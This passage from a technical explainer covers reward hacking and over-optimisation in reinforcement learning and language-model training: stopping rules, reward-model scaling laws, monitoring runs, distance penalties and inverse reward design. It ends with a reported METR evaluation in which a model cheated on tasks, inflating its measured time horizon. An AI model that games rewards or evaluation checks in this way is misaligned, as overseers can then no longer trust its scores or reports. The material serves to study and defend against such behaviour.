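The proxy return also rises more slowly after the robot hits the face, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. The designer estimates $\theta$, the largest angle she thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. An angle of 0° means that they rank all policies alike, and 180° that they are opposites. She keeps policy $\pi_i$ and stops as soon as the next step would give

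$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1} - \eta_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\, \lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the gain in proxy return per unit of change in behaviour, where $\eta_i$ is the list of frequencies under policy $\pi_i$. On the right, $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$ is the fastest possible gain in any direction a change of policy can produce.

For the cleaning robot, the proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit of change at first and by 0.71 along the face. The true angle is 60°, so the threshold is $0.87 \times 1.41 = 1.22$, and training stops when the idle time runs out, which is where the true return is highest. If the designer believed the angle was at most 25°, the threshold would be 0.60, so training would continue and the true return would drop back to 1.

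If $\theta$ is at least as large as the real angle, the rule provably stops training before the true return falls. When the rate of gain keeps decreasing during training, which is typical of steepest ascent, the rule also picks the policy with the best worst case. Otherwise, the rule may stop too soon, but the true return still won't have fallen. If $\theta$ is too small, the true return may fall before the rule stops training. The rule also requires the frequencies $\eta$, which in any large environment the designer would have to estimate from extra episodes.

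Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small environments such as grids, random transition tables and trees, using randomly generated pairs of rewards and an algorithm that was given the environment's rules. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments. The rule must stop training as soon as the return would fall under at least one possible true reward within the angle, and usually the return under the actual true reward would have kept rising.

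### Over-optimising a reward model

The same rise and fall occurs with a learned reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the large one.

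They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero when the optimised model gives every answer the same probability as the original model and grows as the two move apart. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The first applies when the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly errors in the reward model lower it later.

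With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$, the true score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta) = 2$, where it is 1 above the original model's average. The KL divergence, $d^2$, is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak comes at about 147 answers per prompt. With about 22,000 answers per prompt, $d$ is 3 and the true score falls to 0.75 above that average, although the reward model would rate the chosen answer higher.

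Random errors alone would not cause this drop. If a reward model's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, an answer rated 2 above average would really be about 1 above average. Picking higher-rated answers would still help, but only about half as much as the ratings suggested. Gao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

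Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted little better than chance. When two language models of different sizes were trained against the same reward model, the larger one improved less, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the initial model. This differs from Pan and colleagues' finding, though Gao and colleagues tested only two language model sizes.

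Later work supports the general shape more than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula.

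Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the achievable gain. Moving further from the original model than about $\log M$ brings no more true reward and risks over-optimisation, so a designer with more labels can move further. But extra labels help slowly, since going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ and raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

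Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak score when the labels had no errors, and about 95% to 96% when a third of them were flipped. Growth proportional to $\log M$, without the square root, fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels. They only selected or reweighted answers that the original model had written, so they haven't tested the formula on reinforcement learning. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, so their tests leave out any gap between what people choose and what they want.

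### Watching a training run

In a real project nobody knows $\theta$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in advance, so the designer has to look for the peak while training runs:

1. Before training, she chooses a task measure, decides how often to apply it, and arranges to save the policy each time.
2. At each evaluation, she runs the current policy on fresh episodes and plots the task measure beside the training reward.
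3. She watches the episodes with the highest training reward, along with a few random ones. A new exploit often shows up among the top episodes before it is common enough to change the average.
4. If the training reward keeps rising while the task measure falls, she stops and goes back to the saved policy with the best task measure.
5. She then repairs the reward, or collects labels on the latest episodes and refits the reward model, before training continues.

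If both curves stay roughly flat, as they did in Verma's software-repair run, the agent is probably learning little, and the designer should check the learning signal first.

The evaluations use environment steps. Suppose the success rate drops from 60% to 50% between two evaluations. With 50 episodes in each, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the drop could easily be chance. With 400 episodes in each, the standard error is 3.5 points and the drop is fairly convincing. If an episode lasts 200 steps, each of these larger evaluations takes 80,000 steps, or 8% extra when there is one per million training steps. If people have to judge the episodes, labels will be the main cost, and she may have to accept fewer evaluations. Sudden shifts like those in the traffic simulator are a reason not to space evaluations too widely, and to start monitoring afresh whenever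 she enlarges the network.

Going back to a saved policy wastes all the steps taken since, and stopping for good gives up whatever the agent might still have learned. Refreshing the reward model lets learning continue, but it needs new labels each time. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run that covers distance $d$ into $k$ stages, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final true score by

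$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. If every stage needs the same number of labels, the designer has to double the total number of labels for each further gain of the same size. The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every stage, and it must fail when the stages become very short.

When the task measure is impractical to apply often, software can compare the agent's actions with those of a trusted policy and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Pan and colleagues tested three such detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 policies. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, where guessing gives 50%. The best result was 89%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one set. A designer can use these alarms to choose which episodes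 to watch, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the agent is behaving as intended.

### Which distance to penalise

The designer can also keep the policy from moving too far from the original model. The usual method in language model training is to penalise the KL divergence between the two by subtracting it, scaled by a coefficient, from the reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, and penalised models scored no better than unpenalised ones at the same distance from the original. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

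Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong distance, because it compares the probabilities of actions, and a small change in actions can lead to very different states. Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and a single choice at the start decides whether the agent spends the rest of it in a part of the environment where the proxy is wrong. The trusted policy goes there 1% of the time and the new policy 50%. The KL divergence for that choice is 1.6, but averaged over all the steps it is 0.0016. The KL divergence between the states the two policies visit is about 1.6.

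Their own proposal is to penalise the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits, which is even more sensitive to states that the trusted policy rarely enters:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1$$

Here $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that the new policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_{\text{base}}$ is the same share for the trusted policy. In the example, the divergence is about 24.

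This choice follows from their definition of a reasonable proxy, which is one that has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions of the trusted policy. Reward hacking then means that optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the trusted policy had. The correlation limits how wrong the proxy can be in familiar states, and the divergence limits how much the agent can exploit unfamiliar ones. The agent maximises

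$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the average proxy reward per step and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward under the trusted policy. If the result is higher than the trusted policy's own average, the true return has provably improved. With $r = 0.8$ and a divergence of 24, the average proxy reward has to rise by about three standard deviations before the improvement is certain. With a perfect correlation, the penalty disappears.

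Laidlaw and colleagues report that this penalty led to more true reward than penalising actions in all their test environments, including the traffic and pandemic simulators and a language model trained on human feedback. In some environments, they struggled to set the action penalty so that it prevented hacking but still allowed real improvement. Measuring the divergence requires training a discriminator network alongside the policy, as in adversarial imitation. The designer also needs a trusted policy that is already reasonably good, and an estimate of $r$, which requires some true judgements of that policy's behaviour. Like any distance penalty, this one slows learning most where the best policy is very different from the trusted one.

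Two later papers build on this definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the training method. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the rewards it corrects with feedback are not hackable in this sense.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

A distance penalty makes the agent cautious about everything the trusted policy doesn't do. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed a more selective caution in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind when she wrote it. It assumes that she picked a reward that leads to good behaviour there, as Ratner and colleagues later assumed in their method for combining rewards. If $\tilde w$ is the reward she wrote and $w$ a possible true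 reward, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto e^{\,\beta\, J_w(\tilde w)}$$

where $J_w(\tilde w)$ is the true return, under $w$, of an agent trained on $\tilde w$ in those environments, and $\beta$ is how reliably she picks good rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

Suppose the designer wrote a reward of 10 for reaching a goal and −1 per step, using maps that contained no lava. Her reward for a lava tile is 0, but that number had no effect on any of her maps, so −10, 0 and 10 remain equally plausible as the value she intended. On a new map, a two-step route to the goal crosses one lava tile, and a detour takes six steps. Her reward as written gives 8 for the short route and 4 for the detour. Averaging over the three plausible values gives the same totals, so uncertainty alone does not change the agent's choice. The agent takes the detour only if it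 plans for the worst plausible case, where the short route gets −2 and the detour still gets 4.

The method needs no new labels, but the agent has to work out how each of many alternative rewards would have performed in the original environments, which means solving a planning problem for each one. With deep reinforcement learning, that would take a great deal of computation. Caution also lowers return when the unfamiliar thing is harmless. If lava turns out to be worth 0, the detour wastes 4 points, and the agent will keep taking it until someone tells it that lava is harmless. The agent must also recognise lava as something new. In the traffic simulator, a stationary car on a ramp is not a new kind of object, so an agent that looks only for unfamiliar objects would miss that problem.

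### When the agent games the task measure

All this monitoring assumes that the task measure can be trusted. In June 2026, METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, published an estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated on some tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success, and considered neither figure robust.

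The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 23 because of one scoring decision. METR was evaluating the model, not training it, so an agent can exploit a measure even if it is kept out of training. An automatic check that accepted the cheating would have made the model look far more capable than its honest work justified. A designer who plotted that check's scores beside the training reward might have seen both rise together.

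When a designer uses a task measure to decide when to stop training or which policy to keep, that measure becomes part of training, as the success rate did in Eureka's search. She should therefore judge the final policy by a second measure that influenced neither decision. She should also decide what counts as cheating before she sees the scores, and examine enough successful episodes to find out how the agent succeeded.
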